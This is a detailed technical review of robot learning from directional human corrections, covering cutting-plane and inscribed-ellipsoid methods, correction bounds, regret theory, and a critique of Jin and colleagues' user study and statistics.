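Stephen Boyd's Stanford lecture slides on localization methods, the family this algorithm belongs to, call a cut "neutral" if it passes through the current point and "deep" if it removes that point with some margin. Using the size of a correction can produce a deep cut. If the person lifts the cup from 5 cm to 8 cm and the robot assumes that 8 cm is better, then 0.39θ₁ + 0.3θ₂ must be less than 0.21. The guess (1, 0) gives 0.39, well over the limit. If θ₁ can lie between 0 and 2 and θ₂ between −2 and 2, the possible weights fill a rectangle of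 area 8. The deep cut leaves an area of 2.8 and the neutral cut leaves 4, so the robot rules out fewer weights with the neutral cut in exchange for protection against over-corrections.

### Two cuts by hand

The guess (1, 0) is the centre of this rectangle, and any straight line through the centre of a rectangle cuts it in half. The first upward push therefore reduces the area from 8 to 4.

For its next guess, the robot can take the centroid of what remains, the point at which the shape would balance. This is (0.833, −0.917), and the robot plans 2.917/3.667 = 0.795, or just under 8 cm. The person wants about 8.3 cm and pushes up again. At this height, u² changes at a rate of 1.591 and the fixed term at a rate of −0.409, so the second cut is

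1.591θ₁ + θ₂ < 0.409

| Guess | Planned height | Push | Weights kept | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5.0 cm | up | θ₁ + θ₂ < 1 | 4.00 |
| (0.833, −0.917) | 7.95 cm | up | 1.591θ₁ + θ₂ < 0.409 | 1.82 |

Substituting the person's weights into the left-hand side of the second cut gives 0.295, so they stay in the remaining set. That set is now a triangle with corners at (0, −2), (0, 0.409) and (1.514, −2).

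For a robot with a single decision, each boundary consists of all the weights for which the current height is the planned height. The first cut kept the weights that give a planned height above 5 cm, and the second kept those that give one above 7.95 cm. The two pushes do not determine which weight was wrong. The weights (0.2, 0) are still in the triangle, and they give a planned height of 8.3 cm, as the person's own weights do. No valid push on this task could separate these two sets of weights, because both imply the same push at every height.

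Each cut only removes weights, so the robot cannot find θ* if it is outside the starting box. Jin and colleagues recommend making the box as large as possible, provided that the planner can find a motion for all the weights in it. For the cup robot, this condition requires keeping θ₁ above −1. In their experiments, they did not allow negative weights on squared features.

One can also start with a small box and enlarge it if the robot's final motion is unsatisfactory. Jin and colleagues found that even small boxes can produce a wide variety of motions, so a satisfactory motion is weak evidence that the box contains the person's weights. For example, a box in which θ₁ runs only from 0 to 0.4 excludes the cup owner's weights but includes (0.2, 0). The robot can therefore still learn to carry the cup at exactly the right height, and nobody would see a reason to enlarge the box.

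### What the robot has to know

The correction must be in the same form as the robot's control inputs. This is easy with a car, where the person can turn the steering wheel. With an arm whose inputs are joint torques, the robot has to convert the force of a push into torques using the Jacobian, a table of how far the hand moves when each joint turns slightly. Suppose a two-jointed arm is stretched out horizontally, each link is half a metre long, and someone pushes down on the tip with a force of 10 newtons. The push is a metre from the shoulder and half a metre from the elbow, so it produces torques of 10 and 5 newton-metres. Only the ratio of 2 to 1 matters for the cut. If an engineer recorded the push as "down" with equal strength at both joints, the boundary would have the wrong tilt and might exclude the person's weights.

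Other arms need a different conversion. Xie and colleagues used a Franka arm, whose inputs are the velocities of its hand. When someone takes hold of this arm, its motors stop resisting. The robot compares its joint angles before and after the push, uses the Jacobian to calculate how its hand moved and turned, and treats that movement as the correction.

Jin and colleagues do not let people correct the robot's state directly, partly because some robots cannot carry out such a correction. A quadrotor, for example, has to tilt before it can move sideways. A person who wants it further left therefore has to give a tilting command, which takes some understanding of how the machine flies.

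The features must be differentiable, because h consists of their slopes. A feature that equals 1 when the cup is above the laptop and 0 everywhere else has a slope of zero almost everywhere. A push towards the edge of the laptop would not change this feature until the cup crossed the edge, so the correction would have no effect on the feature's weight. A smooth measure of distance from the laptop avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues place no other restriction on the features, which could even come from a neural network.

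The robot also needs a model of its dynamics. If the model is wrong, the boundary may have the wrong tilt, though it still passes through the guess because the planner used the same model. In the two-move example, the main benefit of an early upward push is that it brings the cup closer to the tray. A model that ignored the first move's effect on the final height would miss this benefit, and the robot would then rule out every pair of positive weights.

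The dynamics model predicts how the push would affect the later states, so the robot does not need an intended trajectory. Because this prediction is about the robot, engineers can test it without knowing what the person had in mind.

The robot calculates each cut from the motion it planned rather than the one it carried out. Jin and colleagues argue that noise in the robot's movements therefore does not enter the algorithm or affect the result. Noise doesn't affect the matrices H₁ and H₂, but it can affect the correction, because the person reacts to the motion they see. Suppose the robot plans to carry a cup at 8 cm, but its badly calibrated arm carries it at 9 cm. The person wants the cup at 8.3 cm, so they push down. The robot infers that the cup should be lower than 8 cm and discards the weights that represent what the person wants.

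### Restarting the task or carrying on

In Jin and colleagues' main version, the robot restarts the task after each update. It plans the whole motion using its new guess of the objective, carries it out while the person watches, and uses the person's correction to make one cut. If the person gives several corrections during a run, the robot can average them before making the cut, since they all refer to the same plan.

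The robot can learn from a correction without finishing the run. Jin and colleagues tested the method on a real quadrotor that had to fly through a gate. On the third attempt, it stopped automatically because it was about to hit a pillar. The person had already pushed it away from the pillar, and the robot could still use this correction because it had the full plan from which to calculate the cut. The quadrotor succeeded on the fourth attempt.

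Many household tasks are hard to repeat from the beginning. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an on-the-fly version, in which the robot makes the cut immediately, chooses new weights and plans again from its current state. They state that all the theory still applies. The derivation needs only a plan from a known starting state, which can be the current one. They did not use this version in their experiments.

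Xie and colleagues tested on-the-fly updates, but for learning safety limits rather than a whole objective. Their robots use model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first input and then plans again. A correction therefore always applies to the first input of the latest plan, and all other entries in the list a are zero. As in the original method, one of the boundaries from each correction passes through the current guess. In two simulated games, each update took about 0.15 seconds, a pause they report players could not notice. On the physical arm, the learning ran as a separate process and did not interrupt the controller.

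Updating during the task lets the person see the effect of a correction on the current attempt, which Bajcsy and colleagues also aimed for with their mug-carrying robot. But a correction late in a task gives information only about what is still to come. Once the two-move robot has made its first move, nothing the person does during that run can show how much they mind height on the way. If people tend to wait until the end of a task to step in, the robot will have to repeat the task to learn about the beginning.

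## Choosing the next guess and deciding when to stop

Every cut passes through the robot's current guess, so the choice of guess affects how much a correction removes. Suppose the cup robot had started in a corner of its rectangle of possible weights, with the guess (1.9, 1.9). It would have planned to carry the cup at a height of about 2 mm, the person would have pushed up, and the cut would have removed less than 2% of the area. The cut through (1, 0), in the middle of the rectangle, removed half. With the corner guess, a push the other way would have removed nearly everything. But the robot doesn't know in advance which way the person will push, and a cut near the centre removes a sizeable part of the area either way.

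A rectangle has an obvious centre, but after a few cuts the remaining set is an irregular polygon, or a polytope if there are more than two weights, and there are several reasonable ways to define its centre.

### The largest ellipsoid that fits

Jin and colleagues fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside the remaining set and use its centre as the next guess. The idea comes from *The method of inscribed ellipsoids* (Tarasov, Khachiyan and Èrlikh, 1988), which uses it to solve convex optimisation problems.

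An ellipsoid is a stretched ball. Take a ball of radius 1, stretch it with a symmetric matrix S and move its centre to the point c. The volume of the result is proportional to the determinant of S, so the robot has to solve this problem:

maximise log det S, subject to ‖S·hⱼ‖ + hⱼ·c ≤ −bⱼ for every boundary j

Here hⱼ and bⱼ are the numbers the robot calculated from the jth correction. The left-hand side of the constraint is the largest value of hⱼ·θ in the ellipsoid, so the constraint keeps the whole ellipsoid on the permitted side of the boundary. The sides of the starting box add two constraints of the same form for each weight. In the cup robot's rectangle, S scales the ball by 1 along θ₁ and by 2 along θ₂, and c is (1, 0). The ellipse therefore extends to θ₁ = 1 + 1 = 2, where it touches the rectangle's right edge.

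The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best ellipsoid without getting stuck in a local optimum. Each correction adds a constraint, but the robot can drop any that later cuts have made redundant. Xie and colleagues choose guesses the same way, and each update took less than 30 milliseconds for a simulated pendulum with two weights.

### How much each cut removes

Jin and colleagues take from the 1988 paper a bound on the volume that can remain after a cut through the ellipsoid's centre:

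Vol(Ωₖ) ≤ (1 − 1/r) · Vol(Ωₖ₋₁)

where Ωₖ is the remaining set after k corrections and r is the number of weights. With four weights, at most 75% of the volume remains after each cut, and with seven weights at most 86%. The bound holds whichever way the person pushes, provided the push is valid.

However, it is wrong for two weights, where it says that at most half the area can remain. The largest ellipse in a triangle is centred on the triangle's centroid, and a cut through the centroid parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of the area, or 56%. The cup robot breaks the bound on its second cut. The worked example in the previous section used centroids as guesses. With the ellipse's centre instead, the first three corrections are:

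| Guess | Planned height | Push | Area left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5.0 cm | up | 4.00 | 50% |
| (1, −1) | 7.5 cm | up | 2.08 | 52% |
| (0.556, −1.167) | 10.2 cm | down | 1.14 | 55% |

With a single weight, the formula would imply that one correction removes the entire search region. The triangle's counterparts in three or more dimensions satisfy the bound, so this counterexample does not refute it for Jin and colleagues' robot experiments, which use four to seven weights.

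A safer argument uses the volume of the ellipsoid instead of the volume of the set. After a cut through the ellipsoid's centre, the largest ellipsoid that fits in the remaining set has at most about 0.844 of the old ellipsoid's volume, for any number of weights. The remaining set always fits inside its largest ellipsoid enlarged r times, so the set's volume still shrinks exponentially towards zero. However, the number of corrections the method may need is different.

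### The maximum number of corrections

Jin and colleagues use their bound to calculate in advance how many corrections the robot could need. Let R be the largest absolute value that any weight can take in the starting box. The box then fits inside a cube with sides of length 2R, so its volume is at most (2R)ʳ. After k corrections, the remaining volume is at most

(1 − 1/r)ᵏ · (2R)ʳ

The robot stops when the volume has fallen to (2ε)ʳ, the volume of a cube with sides of length 2ε, where ε is an accuracy that the engineer chooses. Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives the maximum number of corrections:

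K = r·ln(R/ε) / −ln(1 − 1/r)

For the simulated pendulum, r = 4, R = 5 and ε = 0.1. The top of the fraction is 4 × 3.912 = 15.65 and the bottom is 0.288. Their ratio is 54.4, which rounds up to K = 55. With the same ε, a simulated two-jointed arm with five weights and R = 4 needs up to 83 corrections, and the quadrotor game, with seven weights and R = 8, needs up to 199.

These numbers are higher than necessary because the real boxes are smaller than the cubes. The pendulum's weights run from 0 to 5, not from −5 to 5, and four of the quadrotor's seven weights have ranges no wider than 1. The third column below starts from the true volume of each box. The last column starts from the cube again and uses the centre of gravity as the guess.

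| Robot | K | K from the true box | K with centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 4 weights | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| Arm, 5 weights | 83 | 68 | 41 |
| Quadrotor, 7 weights | 199 | 123 | 67 |

For more than a few weights, −ln(1 − 1/r) is close to 1/r, so K is roughly r²·ln(R/ε). Doubling the number of weights therefore roughly quadruples K. With 14 weights instead of seven, the quadrotor's limit would rise from 199 to 828. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 adds fewer corrections, about 105 for seven weights, because ε appears only inside the logarithm.

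The bound grows with the square of r, but the number of corrections the method needs may not. The ellipsoid argument gives a limit that grows roughly like r·ln r. This limit is higher than the first when there are few weights, at about 120 corrections for the pendulum, but with R = 8 it is already lower at nine weights. This fits the abstract of *The method of inscribed ellipsoids*, which describes the method's number of iterations as optimal in order.

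K is the maximum number of corrections, and people will usually stop well before reaching it. In the pendulum test, Jin and colleagues' method took about 10 corrections to find the motion but about 20 to find the weights. People have little reason to keep correcting a motion that already looks right, so the robot may never reach the volume at which it is supposed to stop.

Xie and colleagues use the limit to guarantee that the person will be satisfied. Suppose that the person would accept any weights in a certain ball, and that every correction is valid for all of them. Then no cut can remove any part of the ball, so the remaining volume cannot fall below the ball's volume. If the person were still correcting after K cuts, the remaining volume would have to be smaller than the ball's, which is impossible. The robot must therefore have made an acceptable guess before then. However, the guarantee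 requires an estimate of the ball's size, which is unknown in practice, and its proof relies on the same 1 − 1/r.

Their pendulum task has two weights, which is the case where this bound fails. They give its limit as 17.28 corrections, but that omits a factor of π. Their formula gives 15.6, and neither number is a guaranteed limit. The ellipsoid argument fixes the proof, because the largest ellipsoid in the remaining set can't be smaller than the ball, but it raises the limit to about 63. All ten of their runs reached the required accuracy within 17 corrections, so the method does well on this task even though the guarantee is loose.

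### Other centres and random guesses

With three or more weights, the centroid (centre of gravity) has a better bound than the ellipsoid's centre. A cut through the centroid leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, or about 63%, however many weights there are. This is why the entries in the last column of the table grow only in proportion to r·ln(R/ε).

Jin and colleagues reject the centroid because it takes a lot of computation to find for a set defined by many inequalities. Xie and colleagues add that the problem can be #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist when there are many weights. A robot could estimate the centroid by sampling points from the remaining set, but it might need many points. This objection is weaker for a robot with five weights, because people's time is much more valuable than a computer's, and a few extra seconds of sampling would be worthwhile if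 they saved several corrections.

Two other centres take less computation to find. The Chebyshev centre is the centre of the largest ball that fits in the set, and the robot can find it with a linear program. Its main problem is that it depends on the units of the features. With height in units of 10 cm, the cup robot's Chebyshev centre after the first cut is (0.88, −1.12), and the robot plans a height of 8.3 cm. With height in centimetres, the remaining set is much narrower in one direction, and the largest circle fits in many positions, whose centres give planned heights from 7.5 to 9.8 cm. The ellipsoid stretches along with the set, so it leads to the same plan in any units.

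The analytic centre is the point that maximises the product of the distances to all the boundaries. Jin and colleagues consider it simple and good in practice, but find it harder to predict how much volume a cut through it will remove. The centre also depends on how the robot lists the boundaries, so recording the same cut twice moves it.

Xie and colleagues compared guessing the ellipsoid's centre with guessing a random point from the remaining set, using 50 runs of their pendulum task, in which the robot learns a safety limit instead of an objective. The two methods needed nearly the same number of corrections on average, 11.76 ± 2.14 for the centre and 11.88 ± 3.50 for random guesses. Random guessing took about 25% more computing time because sampling was slower than solving the convex problem.

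This benefit is surprisingly small. If the true weights are equally likely to be anywhere in the set, and the direction of the cut does not depend on the guess, random guesses should need about 39% more cuts than guesses that always halve the volume. The experiment is precise enough to rule out a difference that large. If the ± figures are standard deviations, centring probably saves no more than about 1.3 corrections on average. One possible reason is that a run ended as soon as a guess was close enough to the true weights, which can happen by luck with a random guess. Another possible reason is that each correction in this task also makes a second cut, which need not pass through the guess.

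Choosing the centre did make the number of corrections more predictable, as a rule designed for the worst case should. The test also used only two weights, so it is weak evidence about larger problems, where random points tend to lie near the edge of the set.

### When the volume vanishes but the error doesn't

A remaining set with a tiny volume can still be very long. Jin and colleagues suggest treating ε as an indicator of the distance between the robot's guess and the person's weights. This is reasonable if the set shrinks evenly in all directions, but the volume bound does not guarantee that.

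The cup robot is a clear counterexample. If its weights were (−1, 2), its objective would be

J(u) = −u² + 2u + (u − 1)² = 1

so every height would cost the same. The slope would be zero at every height, which means that (−1, 2) lies on the boundary of every possible cut. The point itself is outside the robot's starting rectangle, but all the boundaries that cross the rectangle fan out from it. As the person's pushes narrow down the right height from above and below, the remaining set becomes a thin wedge around the line

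1.667θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.333

All the weights on this line make the robot carry the cup at 8.3 cm. Inside the rectangle, the line runs from (0, 0.333) to (1.4, −2), a length of about 2.7. More corrections narrow the wedge without shortening it.

With ε = 0.1, the robot stops when the area of the wedge reaches 0.04. By then it has narrowed the right height to within a millimetre, but some of the remaining weights are still about 2.7 apart. If the person keeps correcting ever smaller errors, the ellipse's centre approaches (0.7, −0.83), which is 0.39 from the person's weights of (0.5, −0.5). That distance is nearly four times ε, and no further correction on this task can reduce it.

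Jin and colleagues prove that the volume of the remaining set shrinks to zero. Their claim that the weights converge also requires the corrections to produce boundaries that tilt in enough different ways to close in on θ* from every side. A longer motion can provide this variety. With the two-move robot, early and late pushes give boundaries with different tilts, and the best motion determines both weights. But if the person corrects only the second move, the remaining set becomes a strip as long as the whole starting range for θ_height.

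In the pendulum experiment, the learned weights converged, but the simulated corrections came at random moments. People are likely to push where the error is most visible, which could be the same point in every attempt.

The robot can detect this problem because it has already calculated the ellipsoid. The remaining set fits inside the ellipsoid enlarged r times, so the person's weights cannot be further from the guess than r times the ellipsoid's longest half-axis. If the robot stopped only when that product fell below ε, the weight error would be guaranteed to be below ε. In the cup robot's wedge, the longest half-axis never falls below about 1.36, so the robot would never conclude that it had found the weights. The direction of this axis would also show which combination of weights the robot had failed to learn. A user who only wants the cup at the right height would have no reason to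 wait for the guarantee, but the unlearned combination can matter in a new task.

### Measuring lost performance instead

Jain and colleagues' guarantee for coactive learning limits regret, the gap between the robot's motions and the best ones under the person's own objective, rather than error in the weights. At 5 cm, the cup robot's plan has a cost 0.167 higher than the best plan's. Once the area of the wedge is down to 0.04, the difference is at most about 0.0001, even though the robot's weights are still wrong. Regret does not distinguish among the weights along the wedge because they are equally good for this task.

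So a robot can have low regret and the wrong weights, as the pendulum test showed. But the wedge shows that a guarantee on volume does not rule out wrong weights either.

Much of the recent theory on regret concerns online inverse linear optimisation. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, explain this problem with the example of a junior doctor who watches a senior one. For each patient, the junior doctor recommends one of the available treatments and then sees which one the senior doctor chooses. The senior doctor weighs the attributes of each treatment in a fixed way but never reveals the weights. Regret is the total amount by which the junior doctor's recommendations fall short of the senior doctor's choices, measured by those weights. The available treatments can change completely from one patient to the next, so a bound on regret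 also covers new situations, as long as the learner keeps getting feedback.

The total regret of early methods grew with the square root of the number of rounds, T. According to Gupta and colleagues, Gollapudi and colleagues (2021) reduced this to the order of r·ln T by guessing the centroid of a remaining set, much as a robot could. They also used the John ellipsoid, the largest inscribed ellipsoid, to obtain a bound that does not depend on T but grows faster than exponentially with r.

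The centroid method also gets slower over time, because it has to keep track of every cut. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) describes the resulting computation as prohibitive for large T and asks whether a method could avoid it and keep the logarithmic regret. The slowdown is a minor concern for a robot that receives a few dozen corrections, but it matters for a system that learns from thousands of decisions.

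Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, found a fast method whose total regret is at most proportional to r, however long it runs. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) then proved that the best possible order is √r. Gupta and colleagues reached this order with a method that uses no randomness and runs in polynomial time.

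No method can guarantee an expected total loss below √r, where r is the number of attributes. Suppose there are r rounds and each offers two options that differ in only one attribute, which is new in every round. The learner has no information about that attribute, so it chooses wrongly half the time. If each weight is 1/√r or −1/√r, a mistake adds 2/√r to the loss, and the expected total is √r. Gupta and colleagues prove an upper limit of 12.75·√r for actions and weights of length at most 1. With seven attributes, this limit is about 34. The loss in a single round is at most 2, so the learner could make the worst possible mistake at most about 17 times, however many recommendations it made.

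The learner in these problems sees an action at least as good as its own. This is more information than a directional correction provides, and is closer to a magnitude correction that does not go too far. However, Gupta and colleagues solve the problem through a simpler game that needs only directions. The learner chooses a point p, and an opponent replies with a direction v of length 1 for which (w* − p)·v is not negative, where w* is the hidden list of weights. The learner's loss is this product.

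A directional correction fits this game exactly. The robot names its guess θ, and the correction gives it the direction −h, scaled to length 1. The loss is then the distance between the person's weights and the boundary of the cut, which is 0.71 for the cup robot's first correction. Gupta and colleagues prove that the losses add up to at most 6.4·R·√r, where R is now the greatest possible distance between the first guess and the person's weights. For the cup robot this bound is about 20. The person's weights can therefore be far from the boundary in only a finite number of corrections, however unevenly the remaining set shrinks.

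The method still isn't ready to replace the ellipsoid's centre. A limit of 20 is 28 times the loss from the first correction, so it barely constrains the loss over the first few corrections, which are the ones a person gives. The method also does not rule out any weights or keep its guesses inside the starting box. For the cup robot, a guess could have θ₁ below −1, and the planner would then have no best height to find.

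## What happened when novices taught robots both ways

When Jin and colleagues asked 17 volunteers to teach two simulated robots, the volunteers gave far fewer corrections than these limits allow. In successful rounds, they needed three or four corrections on average with the directional method and eleven or twelve with a magnitude method. This is the main evidence that the directional method works with people. However, the two methods differed in more than whether they used the size of a correction, so the study cannot show that ignoring size caused the improvement.

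### The two games

In one game, a two-jointed arm must swing from pointing down to pointing up without hitting an obstacle. In the other, a quadrotor must fly through a gate and land on a target. Neither robot has any information about the obstacle or the gate. The arm's features are the angle of each joint, the squares of these angles and the squared torque. The quadrotor's are its three position coordinates, their squares and the squared thrust. A fixed penalty for ending away from the target brings each robot there, and the weights on the features determine its route.

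Participants watched the robot carry out its plan and pressed keys to correct it. The robot then updated its weights and tried again. A round counted as a failure if the robot had not completed the task after 20 corrections with the arm or 15 with the quadrotor. For the magnitude method, the program also timed each key press. Longer presses produced larger corrections, up to a maximum at half a second.

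The 17 participants, 16 of them men, all came from Purdue University's College of Engineering and were 20 to 37 years old. Five had no background in robotics, and none had played the games before. After a practice round, each person played five rounds in a row with each method in each game. Jin and colleagues varied which game and which method came first, and did not tell participants which method they were using.

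### Fewer corrections and fewer failures

The table gives averages across participants, with standard deviations. "Early failed rounds" are those a person lost before starting to succeed consistently.

| Game and measure | Directional | Magnitude | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: success rate | 97.65% ± 6.64 | 80.00% ± 31.62 | 0.031 |
| Arm: corrections per successful round | 3.66 ± 2.29 | 11.21 ± 3.62 | 2.94 × 10⁻⁸ |
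| Arm: early failed rounds | 0 ± 0 | 0.82 ± 1.42 | 0.02 |
| Quadrotor: success rate | 94% ± 12.8 | 82% ± 20.9 | 0.032 |
| Quadrotor: corrections per successful round | 3.27 ± 1.88 | 12.20 ± 2.02 | 1.35 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Quadrotor: early failed rounds | 0 ± 0 | 0.24 ± 0.56 | 0.09 |

Participants played 85 rounds with each method in each game. In the arm game, they failed 17 rounds with the magnitude method and two with the directional method. A minority of participants accounted for the difference. Given the average and spread of failures per person, at least eight participants must have failed no arm rounds with the magnitude method, and at least one must have failed four or five of the five.

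Of the 17 failed arm rounds with the magnitude method, 14 came before the person had started to succeed consistently, leaving three later failures, compared with two for the directional method. More practice might therefore have removed much of the gap in success rates, although it would not necessarily have reduced the number of corrections.

In the quadrotor game, participants failed about 15 rounds with the magnitude method and five with the directional method. Only four of the magnitude method's failures came early, and many of the others may have happened because participants ran out of corrections. The limit was 15, and successful rounds with that method took 12.2 on average. A method that needs more corrections will reach the limit more often, so the success rates and correction counts partly measure the same thing. The counts also leave out failed rounds, which makes the magnitude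 method look faster than it was.

In a survey after the games, 10 of the 17 participants said that the robot seemed much "smarter" with the directional method.

### One participant's round with the arm

Jin and colleagues reported the weights from one participant's round. q₁ and q₂ are the angles of the first and second joints, and times are in seconds from the start of a ten-second motion.

| Attempt | q₁² | q₁ | q₂² | q₂ | Torque² | Correction |
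|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | second joint counterclockwise, at 2.2 s |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 0.25 | second joint counterclockwise, at 3.2 s |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.34 | −2.03 | 0.25 | first joint clockwise, at 6.8 s |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.48 | 0.36 | −2.00 | 0.25 | none needed |

The robot's first guess is the centre of its box of possible weights. The weight on q₂ can lie between −3 and 3. The first correction removes roughly the upper half of that range, and the robot's guess moves to the middle of what is left, −1.5.

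A negative weight on q₂ makes larger angles cheaper, so the arm bends its second joint further counterclockwise. Leaving aside torque and the final charge, the cost for a joint is lowest at the angle

−(weight on q) / (2 × weight on q²)

The second joint's lowest-penalty angle goes from 0 to 86 degrees after the first correction and to 171 degrees after the second. The third correction mainly affects the first joint, moving its lowest-penalty angle from 0 to −85 degrees, close to the joint's starting position of −90. The final objective therefore favours folding the arm and keeping it near where it started. The final penalty still makes the arm reach the target, and the resulting path happens to go around the obstacle, even though the objective has no term for the obstacle.

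### Why so few corrections were enough

The arm succeeded long before its weights had settled. After three corrections, the weights on q₁² and torque² were still in the middle of their starting ranges. With ε = 0.1, as in the simulations, the theoretical limit for these starting ranges is 77 corrections. Even if every correction had halved the remaining set of possible weights, the robot would have needed 16 corrections to shrink the set to the required volume.

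People stop correcting when the motion is good enough, and many different weights can produce a motion that avoids an obstacle. If the acceptable weights fill an eighth of the starting box and no correction removes any of them, three corrections that each halve the remaining set would leave only acceptable weights. Jin and colleagues observed that different participants gave different corrections and still succeeded, which suggests that the acceptable region was large. In the pendulum simulation, the motion also settled before the weights did.

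The user study therefore tests the weaker kind of match, in which the robot performs well, and gives little evidence of whether it learned a person's weights. The researchers could not have measured the error in the weights because they did not know the participants' own weights. They also defined success the same way for everyone, so a participant who would have preferred a wider path around the obstacle had no reason to keep correcting the arm after it got past.

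Participants needed few corrections, but not every update was an improvement. In a quadrotor round that Jin and colleagues also reported, the participant pressed "up" twice during the first attempt. The weight on height, which could lie between −8 and 8, jumped from 0 to −3.99, again about the middle of the remaining half. On the next attempt the participant pressed "down", and the weight moved back to −1.89. The quadrotor got through the gate after two more corrections, five in total.

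Ignoring the size of a push protects the robot from a person who pushes too hard, but the robot can still change its weights too much. It moves to the middle of the remaining set of weights whether its motion was slightly or badly wrong. These overshoots do less damage than over-corrections in a method that uses the size of the push, because the weights ruled out by the first correction are still validly ruled out, and the opposite correction removes weights on the other side.

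### One flight with a real quadrotor

Jin and colleagues taught a real quadrotor, a small commercial Parrot Mambo, to fly through a gate. A computer on the ground planned each flight, and one novice corrected the flight with a keyboard. The novice was not one of the researchers and had already succeeded in the simulated game.

The first flight missed the gate on its right side, so the novice pushed the quadrotor the other way. The second was too low, so the novice pushed the quadrotor up. The third ended in the emergency stop described earlier, just after the novice pushed the quadrotor away from the left pillar, and the fourth succeeded.

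Three corrections were enough, as in the simulated games. The quadrotor overshot again, going from missing the gate on the right to nearly hitting the left pillar. The flight shows that the method can work on real hardware, where the robot does not follow its plan perfectly. But it was one person's single success with one gate, and nobody tried the magnitude method for comparison.

### Was it the direction or the update rule?

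Jin and colleagues attribute the difference in the games to over-corrections by novices. That may be true, but the study changed both the information the robot used and the rule by which it updated its weights. A full comparison would have four conditions:

| Update rule | Size and direction | Direction only |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the weights by a fixed step | tested | not tested |
| Cut the remaining set | not tested | tested |

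The most useful missing condition is the fixed-step rule with every key press treated as the same size. If people did much better with it than with the original magnitude method, the size of their corrections caused the trouble. If they still needed eleven or twelve corrections, most of the gain came from making cuts. The condition that uses correction size to make cuts would show whether size can help under a better update rule, for example by allowing the deep cuts described earlier.

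The pendulum simulation gives some reason to suspect the update rule, because the fixed-step method also needed more corrections there, even though every correction in a run had the same size. A later simulation by Xie and colleagues doesn't settle the question. Their magnitude baseline needed about 240 corrections against 12, but it also used a different update rule.

The step size can also determine whether a correction helps, but Jin and colleagues do not report the one they used in the games. They also don't say whether the magnitude method had the same limits on its weights. The directional method's starting box ruled out, for instance, any negative weight on a squared feature, and this alone could have reduced the number of corrections it needed.

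### Holding a key is not like pushing an arm

The games are unconvincing even as a test of how well people control the size of their corrections. Participants had to set the size by how long they pressed a key, while also watching the robot and choosing the right key. A press of a tenth of a second gave a correction of 0.2, and any press longer than half a second gave 1. Someone who pushes a real robot arm can feel its resistance and see how far it moves.

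Participants may not have known that the length of a press mattered. Jin and colleagues describe teaching them how to play but don't mention telling them this, and they deliberately did not tell them which method was in use. According to the instructions in *Learning from Directional Corrections*, the code released for the games, the screen shows the planned motion and a correction changes the next plan. If the magnitude version worked the same way, people could not see the effect of a long press until the next attempt, after the update rule had already changed the weights.

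These problems probably made the magnitude method look worse than it would with a physical robot. The keyboard didn't hurt the directional method, since a key press already specifies a direction. With physical pushes, the size of a correction would be easier to control and its direction would be less precise, and both changes could reduce the gap between the methods.

### How strong the statistics are

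Each participant used both methods, so the natural test is a paired one, which compares each person's two scores. The reported p-values instead match an unpaired test, which treats the scores as coming from two separate groups of 17. For the arm's success rate, an unpaired test on the reported averages and spreads gives t = 2.25 with 32 degrees of freedom, which matches the reported p-value of 0.031. A paired test would have 16 degrees of freedom and could give a stronger or weaker result, depending on whether the same people did well with both methods. Running it would require the individual scores.

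Another problem is that the averages and spreads of the quadrotor's success rates give a t of about 2.0 and a p-value just above 0.05, instead of the reported 2.24 and 0.032. The spread of 12.8 for the directional method also cannot be right if 17 people failed five rounds between them, because the closest possible values are 11.8 and 13.7. There may be a misprint, but the journal version has the same figures.

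The researchers ran six tests without adjusting the significance threshold for their number. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by six would lower it to about 0.008, and only the two differences in the number of corrections would pass. Both would pass easily even in the worst case for a paired test, where the people who needed the fewest corrections with one method needed the most with the other. In that case, t would be about 5.3 for the arm and 9.4 for the quadrotor. These participants therefore almost certainly needed fewer corrections with the directional method as implemented, but the evidence that they succeeded more often is much weaker.

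It is uncertain whether other people would benefit as much. Engineering students and staff may find it easier than most people to work out which torque will move a joint the right way. Only one participant was a woman, which is too few to tell whether the results differ between men and women.

### No independent replication

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the comparison. Xie and colleagues' later user study came from Jin's own laboratory, and its participants taught robots safety limits instead of objectives. Researchers have since studied other questions. For example, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that knowing when a person steps in helps a robot infer their goal from the start of a physical correction, including its initial direction. They did not test whether the robot would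 do better or worse if it ignored the correction's size.

The missing conditions would not be hard to run because the code for both games is public. But its instructions cover only the directional versions, so a new team would probably have to add the fixed-step rule and the timing of key presses.

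## Choosing how people give the direction

The volunteers in the 2022 study pressed keys, so each correction consisted of one input and one sign. Someone correcting a robot in a kitchen is more likely to push its arm, say "farther from the stove" or slide a laptop out of the way. All of these can give the robot a direction, but each loses different information.

### Keys, joysticks and pushes

To press a key, a person chooses a control input and decides whether to increase or decrease it. They don't have to find the best input, because pressing any key gives a valid cut if the sign is right. The keyboard's main drawback is that it limits variety, since at any moment an arm with seven joints offers only seven possible boundaries, one for each joint. People also have to translate what they want into joint movements, which isn't how they normally think about a task like carrying a cup.

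A joystick removes some of that translation. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) used a SpaceMouse, a handheld controller that moves in six ways, to add small adjustments to a robot's actions. This allows diagonal corrections, but the corrections used little of the available freedom. In each of three tasks, two or three directions in the space of seven joints accounted for at least 96% of the corrections' squared size. A robot that learned weights from such corrections might not get boundaries with enough different tilts, although the tilt also depends on the motion the person is correcting.

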